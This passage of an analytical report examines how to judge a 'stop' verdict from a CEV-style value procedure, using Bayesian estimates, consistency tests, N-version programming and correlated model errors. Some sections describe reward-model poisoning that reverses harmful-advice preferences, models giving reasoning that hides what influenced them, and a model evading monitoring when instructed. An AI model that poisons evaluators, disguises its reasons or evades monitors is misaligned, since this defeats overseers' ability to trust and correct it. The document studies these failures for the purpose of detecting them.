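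How often an estimation error causes a false stop depends on the threshold for stopping. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 20% of extrapolated people oppose the system, and that the procedure estimates this share with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a stop required 50% opposition, the estimate would have to be wrong by six standard deviations, which practically never happens. At a threshold of 30%, an error of two standard deviations would be enough, and about one run in 44 would end in a false stop. At 25%, about one run in six would.

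Yudkowsky's rule offers some protection against noise because it gives muddled opposition less weight. If an error leaves people with contradictory objections, the procedure should discount them. But it would not discount consistent objections caused by a reversed sign or by presenting the arguments in only one order.

Yudkowsky later moved the rule out of the initial dynamic, for reasons other than false stops. The change still makes a false stop less likely to happen in this way.

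Some ways of combining wishes have no stable answer. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A procedure that insists on a consistent ranking won't find one, and it might respond by refusing to do anything for this person. A better response would be to offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or to leave the choice to them and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

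A group can have the same problem even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equally large groups of people who are choosing between a powerful system, a limited system and no system:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Powerful | Limited | None |
| B | Limited | None | Powerful |
| C | None | Powerful | Limited |

Suppose two of three groups prefer the powerful system to the limited one, two prefer the limited one to no system, and two prefer no system to the powerful one. If the procedure first compares the two systems and then compares the winner with no system, the result is a shutdown. If it first compares the limited system with no system, the powerful system wins. CEV is not a majority vote, but a team that used majority voting as a shortcut could get a shutdown just because of the order in which a programmer listed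 the options.

A flawed bargaining method can also produce a false shutdown verdict. In one method, which Yudkowsky rejected in his 2023 note on Arbital, the extrapolated people negotiate, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as everyone else's heaven is good. If heaven counts as +1 and nothing at all as 0, failed talks have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for the other 99%, so they would rather have nothing. Yudkowsky worried that the minority could steal the entire future this way. If the minority demanded a shutdown instead, the majority would have good reason to agree, and the procedure would record almost unanimous support for stopping a system that nearly everyone had wanted.

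### Manipulation

The faults described so far are accidental, but some people might want the procedure to fail. Developers have the easiest access, since they decide whom to extrapolate, what information to add and how long to let people reflect. A developer who turned against the project could make a shutdown verdict more likely by giving extra weight to people who already distrust machines.

A developer might forge a shutdown verdict because it would carry more authority than an ordinary refusal. Yudkowsky already lets the programmers switch the system off before the final launch, but that decision would bind only their own project. A verdict that humanity would want the work stopped might persuade other projects to stop as well.

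Outsiders have no off switch, so they have a stronger motive to tamper with the procedure. They might not need to change much. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this on reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge. They trained two leading reward models on 1,000 further examples each, all about medicine or all about finance. Every example paired harmful advice with sound advice, and the harmful advice was marked as better.

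Before this training, one of these models, built on Meta's Llama, preferred the harmful advice in none of the test pairs. It did so in 86% of pairs after training on the medical examples and 97% after training on the financial ones, across seven subjects that the examples had not covered. When Puri and Prakash instead trained the same model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, it preferred harmful advice in under 10% of pairs, so further training alone does not explain the reversal.

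The tampering barely showed up on a standard benchmark. The model's overall score fell about 5 points from 83.8 but stayed above the other reward model's original score. Puri and Prakash note that developers routinely download such models from public sites and use them as they are. A developer who did this and checked only the benchmark would have little reason to be suspicious.

The reversal was incomplete. On broad, open-ended questions, the altered Llama model preferred the harmful answer in only 17% or 37% of pairs, depending on the training subject. Reward models also only score answers, which is much simpler than working out what people would want after long reflection. But any value procedure would probably need a trained component that judges what people prefer, and its builders might well get that component from someone else. An attacker would also find it easier to cause a shutdown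 than to make the AI serve him, because a shutdown requires corrupting only one answer.

Finally, the extrapolated people could manipulate the result. They may know what the AI knows, including that someone will check their answer and what will happen if it fails the check. If they expect the programmers to respond to a shutdown by designing a better system, they might reject one they would otherwise have accepted in order to get the better one. The procedure would have modelled them correctly, but its output would be a bargaining move rather than a rejection of the system. Arbital's design for a vote by the project's contributors tries to prevent this by removing such motives from the extrapolated people.

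### What the output proves by itself

Suppose an engineer sees a stop output, knows nothing else about it, and wants to estimate how likely it is that people really reject the system. An example illustrates how to do this, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. Assume that people truly reject the system with probability 2%, and that the procedure is faulty with probability 20%. A faulty procedure returns "stop" 10% of the time, whatever people want, and a sound procedure is always right.

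It is easiest to imagine 10,000 projects to which these inputs apply:

| | People reject the system (200 projects) | People accept the system (9,800 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure | 160 projects, all of which stop | 7,840 projects, none of which stops |
| Faulty procedure | 40 projects, of which 4 stop | 1,960 projects, of which 196 stop |

In total 360 projects stop, and people really reject the system in 164 of them. That is 45.6%, or about 46%.

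Bayes' rule gives the same result without the imaginary projects. It is a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(reject | stop) = P(stop | reject) × P(reject) / P(stop)

P(reject | stop) is the probability that people reject the system, given that the output is "stop". If people reject the system, the procedure returns "stop" with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they accept it, only a faulty procedure can return "stop", with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The overall probability of "stop" is 0.02 × 0.82 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.036, so P(reject | stop) is 0.82 × 0.02 / 0.036, again about 46%.

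The 46% figure includes the 4 projects in which a faulty procedure happened to give the right answer. These are not strictly genuine verdicts, because people's rejection of the system did not cause the output. Excluding them would lower the figure to 44%. But 46% is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave the machine off, because stopping was the right answer in those projects too.

With these invented inputs, the output is slightly more likely to be false than true, because rejection was so unlikely to begin with. The output is still substantial evidence of rejection. A stop is 41 times as likely if people reject the system as it is if they accept it (0.82 against 0.02), and it raises the probability of rejection from 2% to 46%.

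The answer depends heavily on the 2%. The next table changes only that number and keeps the other invented inputs as they were:

| Probability of rejection before the output | Probability of rejection after a stop output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 2% | 46% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% |

The result reaches one half when the starting probability is about 2.4%. Two engineers could therefore agree on everything about the machine and still reasonably disagree about whether to believe the same output. One might think hardly anybody would turn down so much help after careful thought, while the other thinks careful people are the ones who would worry about handing over so much control. Studying the output more closely can't settle this, because they disagree about what people would want on reflection, which is the question they built the procedure to answer.

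The kind of fault also matters. If the faulty procedures returned "stop" 20% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because a "no" needed so little agreement, the 46% figure would fall to 30%. If every fault were a reversed sign, a faulty procedure would return "stop" whenever people accepted the system, and the figure would be below 8%. These results rest on the same invented inputs, but they show why engineers should ask what their likely faults would do as well as how common they are.

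### When a surprising answer looks like a bug

Bayes' rule supports Arbital's advice to suspect the definition of volition when a procedure finds incoherence everywhere. In the paperclip example, a fault is almost certainly the better explanation, because people are very unlikely to lack a coherent objection to being killed.

Arbital supports the advice with the example of helping a large group of people. Some of them are starving, and one could at least give them pizza with a topping they like. A philosophy on which nothing would count as helping them is wrong about what "help" means. Similarly, a procedure that shuts down because it cannot find anything that people want is most likely based on a wrong account of wanting.

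But this argument is much weaker against a rejection. People can want food, medicine and safety without wanting a particular machine to provide them. It is hard to believe that people want nothing, but not wanting a particular system is an ordinary opinion, and many people hold similar opinions about machines today. An engineer who knows that incoherent results usually come from bad definitions might dismiss a rejection out of habit, even though a rejection is much more likely than an incoherent result to be true.

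Engineers may also find a rejection more surprising than they should, because they wanted the machine to work. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at its output before running it, and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. They would be tempted to override the result, and could easily tell themselves they were correcting an error. A team that had spent twenty years on a machine might react to a stop output the same way.

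The danger grows if the team redesigns the procedure and tries again every time it stops. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, and thought a team that needed more was incompetent. Arbital also warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

To illustrate this warning with the invented inputs, suppose that people really do reject the system. Each design then has an 82% chance of returning "stop" and otherwise lets the system run. Assume also that the designs fail independently, though designs from a single team would often share mistakes. If the team keeps trying designs until one lets the system run, it has a 45% chance of finding one within three attempts and a 91% chance within twelve. A sound procedure would always return "stop" in this example, so any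 design the team accepts must be faulty.

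## What can consistency tests and stated reasons reveal?

Engineers who receive a stop output can leave the machine off while they test the procedure that produced it. They would usually test a program on problems with known answers, but nobody knows the answer here, because the team built the procedure to find out what people would want on reflection.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers use the word "oracle" for any means of telling whether an output is right. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if using one would be too difficult in practice. Such programs are common, since people often write a program to learn something they don't know. One example is a forecast of the climate in 2100, though people alive then will be able to compare it with the actual climate. Nobody will ever be able to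 check a value procedure's predictions about the extrapolated people by asking them.

Metamorphic testing can find some errors without known correct answers, by checking how a program's outputs relate to one another. Suppose a tester has no table of correct sines but knows that 40° and 140° have the same sine. She runs a sine program on both angles. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Matching outputs could still both be wrong, since a program that returned zero for every angle would pass the test.

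Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this in a general form. Let f be the program and x₁, x₂ and so on its inputs. The tester finds a condition P on the inputs that guarantees a condition Q on the correct outputs, and then checks whether the program's own outputs obey it:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For sines, P is the condition that the two angles add up to 180°, and Q is the condition that the two outputs are equal. A single violation proves that the program has made an error, but a program can pass any number of these tests and still make errors.

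### Five relations for a stop output

A team could test a stop output by running the procedure again with one thing changed each time. These are five relations that a genuine verdict would normally satisfy:

1. **Rewording.** The procedure still returns "stop" when the team words the question differently without changing its meaning.
2. **Reordering.** It still returns "stop" when the extrapolated people hear the same arguments in another order.
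3. **Removal.** The output changes when the team takes away the feature that people supposedly object to.
4. **Harmless system.** The procedure does not also reject a system that hardly anyone could mind, such as one that only predicts tides.
5. **Opposite question.** If people would not want the system to run, the procedure answers "yes" when the team asks whether they would want it to stay off.

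Rewording the question catches faults that depend on a particular phrase, such as one that reverses the answer when the question contains a double negative. It misses a sign error that applies throughout the program, because that error reverses the answer to every wording.

Reordering the arguments detects the shortcut of giving them to everyone in one fixed order. If the team also shuffles the options, the test detects majority voting in which the order of comparisons decides the winner. It doesn't detect faults that distort people before they hear any argument.

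Removing the feature that the procedure objects to exposes a procedure that would have rejected anything. If the procedure has mistaken an empty result for a wish for nothing, its verdict stays the same without the feature. But the test can miss a reversed sign, which would make the procedure report whatever people like best about the system as their main objection to it. Suppose they like its ability to cure diseases. Without it, they would like the system less, so the procedure would report weaker opposition, and the output could change from "stop" to "run" as the test requires.

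Testing the procedure on the harmless system, a tide predictor, is a better way to detect a reversed sign, because the reversal would turn people's approval into rejection. The test also detects the empty result, but it would not detect sabotage that changed only the answers about powerful systems.

Asking the opposite question as well catches a procedure that tends to answer "no" regardless of what it is asked. It misses a sign error that reverses both answers, because the reversed answers are still opposites.

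Here is how four faults would probably fare:

| Fault | Rewording | Reordering | Removal | Harmless system | Opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign throughout | Passes | Passes | May pass | Fails | Passes |
| Empty result read as "people want nothing" | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Arguments always in one order | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| People extrapolated in isolation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

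The last row is the padded-cell procedure, whose people object to anything that acts for humanity as a whole. They object however the question is worded and whatever order the arguments come in. They would accept a system that did not act for humanity, they have nothing against tide tables, and they say "yes" when asked whether the machine should stay off. Their answers are all consistent. Consistency tests detect conflicts between answers, so they miss an error that affects every answer in the same way.

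This limit is inherent in consistency testing. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be completely correct, but full agreement does not rule out any score, even both experts getting every question wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the same logic to language models that grade other models' work, and compares it to an error-correcting code that can detect only some errors.

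### Consistency checks on real systems

Fluri and colleagues wanted to find mistakes in models that are better than people at a task, where people can't supply the correct answers. Their clearest example is chess. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, any beginner can see that rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who should win.

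In a test of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A similar test swapped the two sides' positions and found differences above 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. So an excellent player can be consistent nearly all the time and still be badly wrong about a position, and one kind of test can expose errors that another seldom finds.

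Testers can also find more inconsistencies by searching for them deliberately. When Fluri and colleagues used a search program to hunt for bad positions instead of drawing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies. They also tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact that carried the most weight in the model flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A team that tried ten casual rewordings of the shutdown question might therefore miss an eleventh that changed the answer.

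In another experiment, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but approved it on a worse one. We can tell that something is wrong there without knowing the right bail decision. The removal test uses the same kind of reasoning, since making a system more objectionable should not win people over.

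They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo missed this by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of questions and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On a harder test, based on Bayes' rule, the figures were 68.6% and 58.8%. Both models are now old, but GPT-4's much smaller improvement on the harder test suggests that a test suite needs some difficult relations, because a capable procedure could satisfy all the easy ones and still be wrong.

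One consistency test uses the law of total probability, which requires an overall probability to equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each case. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a value procedure estimates that half of the extrapolated people would trust the system's makers. It also estimates that 20% of those who trust them and 60% of those who don't would oppose the system. Overall opposition must then be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. If the same procedure reports 55%, at least one of its estimates is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier language models on this law and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistently incoherent models also tended to give answers further from the truth, and the length of their reasoning made no difference.

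Earlier work on forecasting also supports using consistency checks to warn of error. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten logical checks on forecasts by models from several companies. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, a model that gives each of two rivals a 60% chance of winning the same election will lose money to anyone who bets against both. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but results on other checks had little relation to accuracy.

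However, they could not use this to improve forecasts. They built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Similarly, tuning a value procedure to pass the five tests might remove the symptoms of a fault without fixing it.

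### Language models that choose to leave

A chatbot's decision to leave a conversation may be the closest thing to a stop output that anyone has tested in this way. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let language models leave by calling a software tool, writing a particular string of text, or answering a question the researchers inserted about whether they wanted to continue.

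In conversations taken from real users, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the form of the option to leave. The true range is probably lower, because some apparent decisions to leave were not decisions and because other models wrote the earlier replies in these conversations, which raised the rate of leaving by up to four times in a separate test. After correcting for both problems, the researchers estimated a range of 0.06% to 7%.

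The mistaken decisions closely resemble false stops. The researchers examined 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, seemed to prefer leaving when asked. In 1,852 of them (22%), it had misunderstood the situation. For example, after a user had been asking for translations, the model treated the question about leaving as another text to translate. Asking the model to confirm that it wanted to leave caught only 3 of the mistakes, or 166 if the model reasoned in writing first. Asking a value procedure to confirm its verdict could fail in the same way, because whatever made it misread the first question may also make it misread the second.

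Newer models may misread their instructions less often. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested ten frontier models for self-consistency, and its audit found few malformed answers.

One model in the leaving study, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, wanted to leave almost every kind of conversation. To check whether the test material was the cause, Ensign and colleagues gave it 59 neutral requests that offered no obvious reason to leave. It left 59% of the time when the inserted question mentioned leaving first, and 11% when it mentioned continuing first. A larger model from the same developer, trained on identical data, did not behave like this, so the researchers suspect that something went wrong in training. The neutral requests served the same purpose here as the harmless system, and swapping the two options revealed a second problem, which is that the model's choice depended heavily on their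 order.

Order effects were also hard to correct for. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the first position on some requests and the second on others. Qwen's preferred position reversed when the researchers shortened the question. A team therefore could not measure the effect once and subtract it from every later result.

Changes in wording usually affected how often the models left conversations, but not which kinds they left. Switching between the tool, the string and the inserted question did change which requests the models left, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not conclude that the preferences were meaningless, since people's survey answers also depend on wording. That seems fair for a study of chatbots, where rates of 5% and 8% support roughly the same conclusions. But a shutdown verdict depends on whether a threshold is crossed, so a shift of that size could decide it.

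### Checking an objection against facts and values

Engineers have little to examine if the procedure outputs only "stop". Suppose it adds that people object because nobody could switch the system off. The engineers can then check whether the off switch works, ask living people whether they would mind a powerful machine without one, and add a better switch to see if the output changes.

A named objection can quickly expose faults that the five relations mostly miss. If the sign is reversed, the report might say that people reject the system because it would cure their diseases, and any reader would notice the mistake. If the objection is that the switch doesn't work when in fact it does, the procedure has been extrapolating people from false information about the system. The verdict might stay the same after that information is corrected, but the team would need a new run to find out.

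The objection is harder to check against people's present values when it has greater "distance", Yudkowsky's term for how difficult an extrapolated wish would be to explain to people now. When the distance is short, asking living people provides a rough check. Their ready agreement is good evidence that the procedure has represented them properly, but if they are indifferent, something is probably wrong, because a short-distance wish is by definition one they would accept.

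At medium distance, the team might have to teach a group of volunteers for years before the objection made sense to them. A quicker test would be to teach them only part of the material and see whether their opinions move in the direction the procedure predicted. A match with the prediction would be only moderate evidence, because a teacher who knows the expected answer can easily steer the volunteers towards it.

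When the extrapolation covers a long distance, people can't understand the objection, so their disagreement isn't evidence either way. The team can still check any factual claims in the argument, and engineers may be able to examine some steps of the extrapolation separately, even if nobody can follow the whole chain. But a long-distance verdict that passes these checks has passed a much easier test than a short-distance verdict that people recognise as their own.

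The padded-cell procedure shows how misleading a respectable reason can be. The simulated people object that no machine should act for humanity as a whole. The objection passes both checks, because the system really would do so and many living people might agree that it shouldn't. But the simulated people hold this view only because they spent fifty years alone.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

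Checking an objection helps only if the objection produced the output. A saboteur could attach a plausible reason to a forged verdict. A procedure that no one had tampered with could do much the same by accident, if one component reached the verdict and another explained it afterwards. Current language models also give reasons for their answers, and researchers can test how good those reasons are.

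One way to test an AI's stated reasons is to compare them with the reasons people give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often 19 frontier models chose the right answer when judging other models' answers, and how closely their explanations matched the key reasons that human judges had identified. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on the second measure. OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on it than a model with similar accuracy, so the two could look equally good to anyone who checked only their choices. A shutdown verdict could likewise be right even if the objection given for it was wrong. Engineers who dismissed the verdict because they had disproved the objection would then be making a mistake.

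However, a model's stated reasons may match human reasons without having caused its answer. A better test is to change something that might influence the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model OpenAI released in September, describes such tests. In some, researchers made a controlled change to the task, such as adding a hint. A second model then tried to tell whether the change had influenced Astra's answer, using the written reasoning alone, Astra's actions and final answer, or all three. In other tests, the second model tried to work out which steps Astra had taken, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. To score well, the second model had to detect these things when they were present and not report them when they were absent.

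When given only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence and was sometimes empty. The gap mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned for longer.

The gap did not close in two sets of tasks, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions involving a patient's opinion. Changing the task shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which would have led a reader to think Astra had reached its answer for other reasons. Yet on the same health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so how much a model discloses can depend on whether it explains itself in its reasoning or in its final answer.

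OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from such deliberate tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, but concluded that researchers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers had signed a paper a year earlier that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

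Written reasons may still be useful, but this evidence suggests that engineers should treat a named objection as a hypothesis about what caused the output and test it by experiment. The removal test changes the feature that the objection names, but the team should also change things that the objection doesn't name. If adding a working off switch makes no difference, but moving one argument from the beginning to the end changes the verdict from "stop" to "run", the missing switch probably wasn't the reason for the verdict.

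### Genuine verdicts that fail

Some of the five relations can also fail when nothing is wrong with the procedure, because what people want doesn't always follow them. Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that must hold as a matter of logic, so that every violation was a real error, and accepted that this would find fewer errors.

Suppose people object to the system for two reasons, either of which would be enough to produce "stop". Removing one reason leaves the output unchanged, so the verdict fails the removal test even though both objections are sincere. The team could fix this by removing both reasons together. It could do less about the people Yudkowsky describes, who do not want a soulless machine to predict them. The value procedure has to predict them whichever system the team asks about, so the answer may still be "stop" when the team asks about the tide predictor.

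Muddle, the self-contradiction in people's wishes, causes more trouble. People might predictably regret both running the system and shutting it down. A procedure that modelled them accurately would then report opposition to both and fail the opposite-question test, even though both objections were real. If people are easily swayed by wording, an accurate model of them would also give unstable answers. In the 2004 design, enough muddle leads to a halt from chaos, so the record might show no verdict when there had been a confused but serious one.

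Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing the estimates behind the outputs. If the threshold is 50%, and two wordings yield 52% and 49% opposition, the output flips even though estimated opposition has barely changed. Paleka and colleagues designed their measure of inconsistency with this in mind, pointing out that nobody would throw out an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A jump from 80% to 20% would be much harder to explain by people's ordinary indecision, especially after an extrapolation that was supposed to make them better informed.

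A more thorough test, such as a program that searches millions of wordings for one that flips the output, will find more faults, but it will also find more wordings that would confuse people whose objection is sound. A team has to decide in advance how large an inconsistency counts as failure, or it will be tempted to set the standard after seeing which answer the inconsistency calls into question.

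### What a pass is worth

In the example with invented inputs, 360 projects stopped, and people really rejected the system in 46% of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that genuine verdicts pass all the tests 90% of the time and false stops pass them all 30% of the time. For simplicity, the few projects in which a faulty procedure happened to be right count as genuine.

| | People reject the system | People accept the system | Probability of rejection |
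|---|---|---|---|
| Stop output | 164 | 196 | 46% |
| Passes the tests | 147.6 | 58.8 | 72% |
| Fails the tests | 16.4 | 137.2 | 11% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. After a stop output, the odds of a true rejection are 164 to 196, or about 0.84. A true rejection is three times as likely to pass the tests as a false stop, so a pass triples the odds to about 2.5, a probability of about 72%. On these invented inputs, the tests help quite a lot, but more than a quarter of the stops that pass are still false, and a tenth of the true rejections fail.

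The padded-cell procedure passes all five tests for the same reason, so the five relations should not be treated as separate pieces of evidence, and further tests of the same kind would add almost nothing. If each relation tripled the odds, passing all five would multiply them by 243 and bring the probability above 99%, but that calculation assumes that a fault which has passed four tests is no more likely than any other to pass the fifth.

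The 30% is therefore the number to worry about, and it depends on which faults are common. The next table changes only that invented figure:

| Share of false stops that pass | Probability of rejection after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 46% |

If most false stops come from crashes and empty results, the true figure may be near the top of the table, and a pass would be strong evidence. If most come from a bad theory of what people would become, the figure may be near the bottom, where a pass provides no evidence.

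A team can also move itself down the table by adjusting the procedure to remove inconsistencies, because each adjustment makes a pass more likely whether or not it removes the fault. Paleka and colleagues kept some checks out of their adjustments. Without those checks, they would have missed that the adjustments had not made the forecasts more consistent in general. A team testing a value procedure would likewise need to keep some of its tests away from the people who build and repair it.

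## What does repeating or rebuilding the procedure show?

To catch errors that consistency tests miss, a team needs a separate answer. It could get one by running the same code again, asking other programmers to write a new program from the same specification, or writing a new specification of "what people would want" and building a program from that.

### Three ways to get a second answer

Running the same code again exposes random errors. If a memory fault flips a single bit and turns "run" into "stop", a second run would almost certainly return "run". A rerun can also show that the answer depended on luck. No computer could simulate every path a person's growth might take, so the procedure would probably pick some paths at random. But if a programmer has reversed a sign, every rerun will give the same wrong answer.

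A second program written from the same specification can expose coding errors. New programmers probably won't reverse the same sign or interpret the same empty list as a wish for nothing. If their program returns "run" where the original returned "stop", the two teams can compare intermediate results until they find where the programs first differ. However, if the specification itself is flawed, for example because it tells them to extrapolate each person in isolation, both programs will have the same flaw and comparing them won't reveal it.

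To expose an error of definition like that one, the engineers need a second specification from another group, which would decide for itself whom to extrapolate, what to tell them, and how they should influence one another. If this group lets the simulated people talk to one another, and they do not object to the system, the engineers have a good reason to re-examine the choice to isolate them.

Writing the same idea down twice is not enough to catch a mistake in the idea. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two earlier projects that tried to duplicate specifications. In one, the team produced two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they agreed, which let the team fix mistakes before anyone wrote the programs. The other used three specifications in three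 different languages, but one person wrote them all, so any misunderstanding that person had could have entered all three. Likewise, if a team translated its account of human volition from English into formal logic, its idea of healthy moral growth would carry over unchanged, along with any mistakes in it.

### Separately written programs that fail together

N-version programming means building several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both would fail on only one input in a million. A common-cause fault, a single error that affects several supposedly independent versions, would make them fail together far more often.

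Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students all worked from one specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

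Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. That is about ten times the 127 that independent failures would have produced, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

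Some programs failed together because students had made the same mistake in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The students' training does not seem to explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, since they had already corrected ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

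Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests.

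On a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using different programming languages made surprisingly little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

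Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took the majority answer failed 131 times. Most of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs, since more than half of the single programs never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

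Two teams building a value procedure would probably struggle with the same parts of it, such as what to do when a person's wishes conflict. Having the second team work in a different office and use a different programming language might not prevent this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

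### Different AI models, similar mistakes

A value procedure would probably use trained models to predict what people would think, so a team might try to make its second version independent by using a model from another company. Researchers have measured how much independence this provides for current language models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate expected by chance was a third, because each question had three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong,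 although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An engineer who used those two as independent checks would have gained almost nothing over using one.

A shutdown question has only two answers, so two versions that both get it wrong will always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong on the same questions, and raw agreement is a poor guide to that. Suppose two versions each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no test questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for this:

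κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the versions agree no more often than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. If the two versions in the example agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, so their high rate of agreement would partly reflect shared mistakes.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that κ between models from different developers rose as the models became more capable. If value procedures followed the same pattern, better ones would make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common. In the same study, models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. So if a team asked a second model to grade the first one's verdict, the second could approve it because the two models were similar.

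Multiple-choice tests are very different from predicting what people would want, but models' errors are also correlated on more open questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models, using questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Changing the model is therefore a better check than rerunning the same one, but it is far from an independent check.

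Adding many more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

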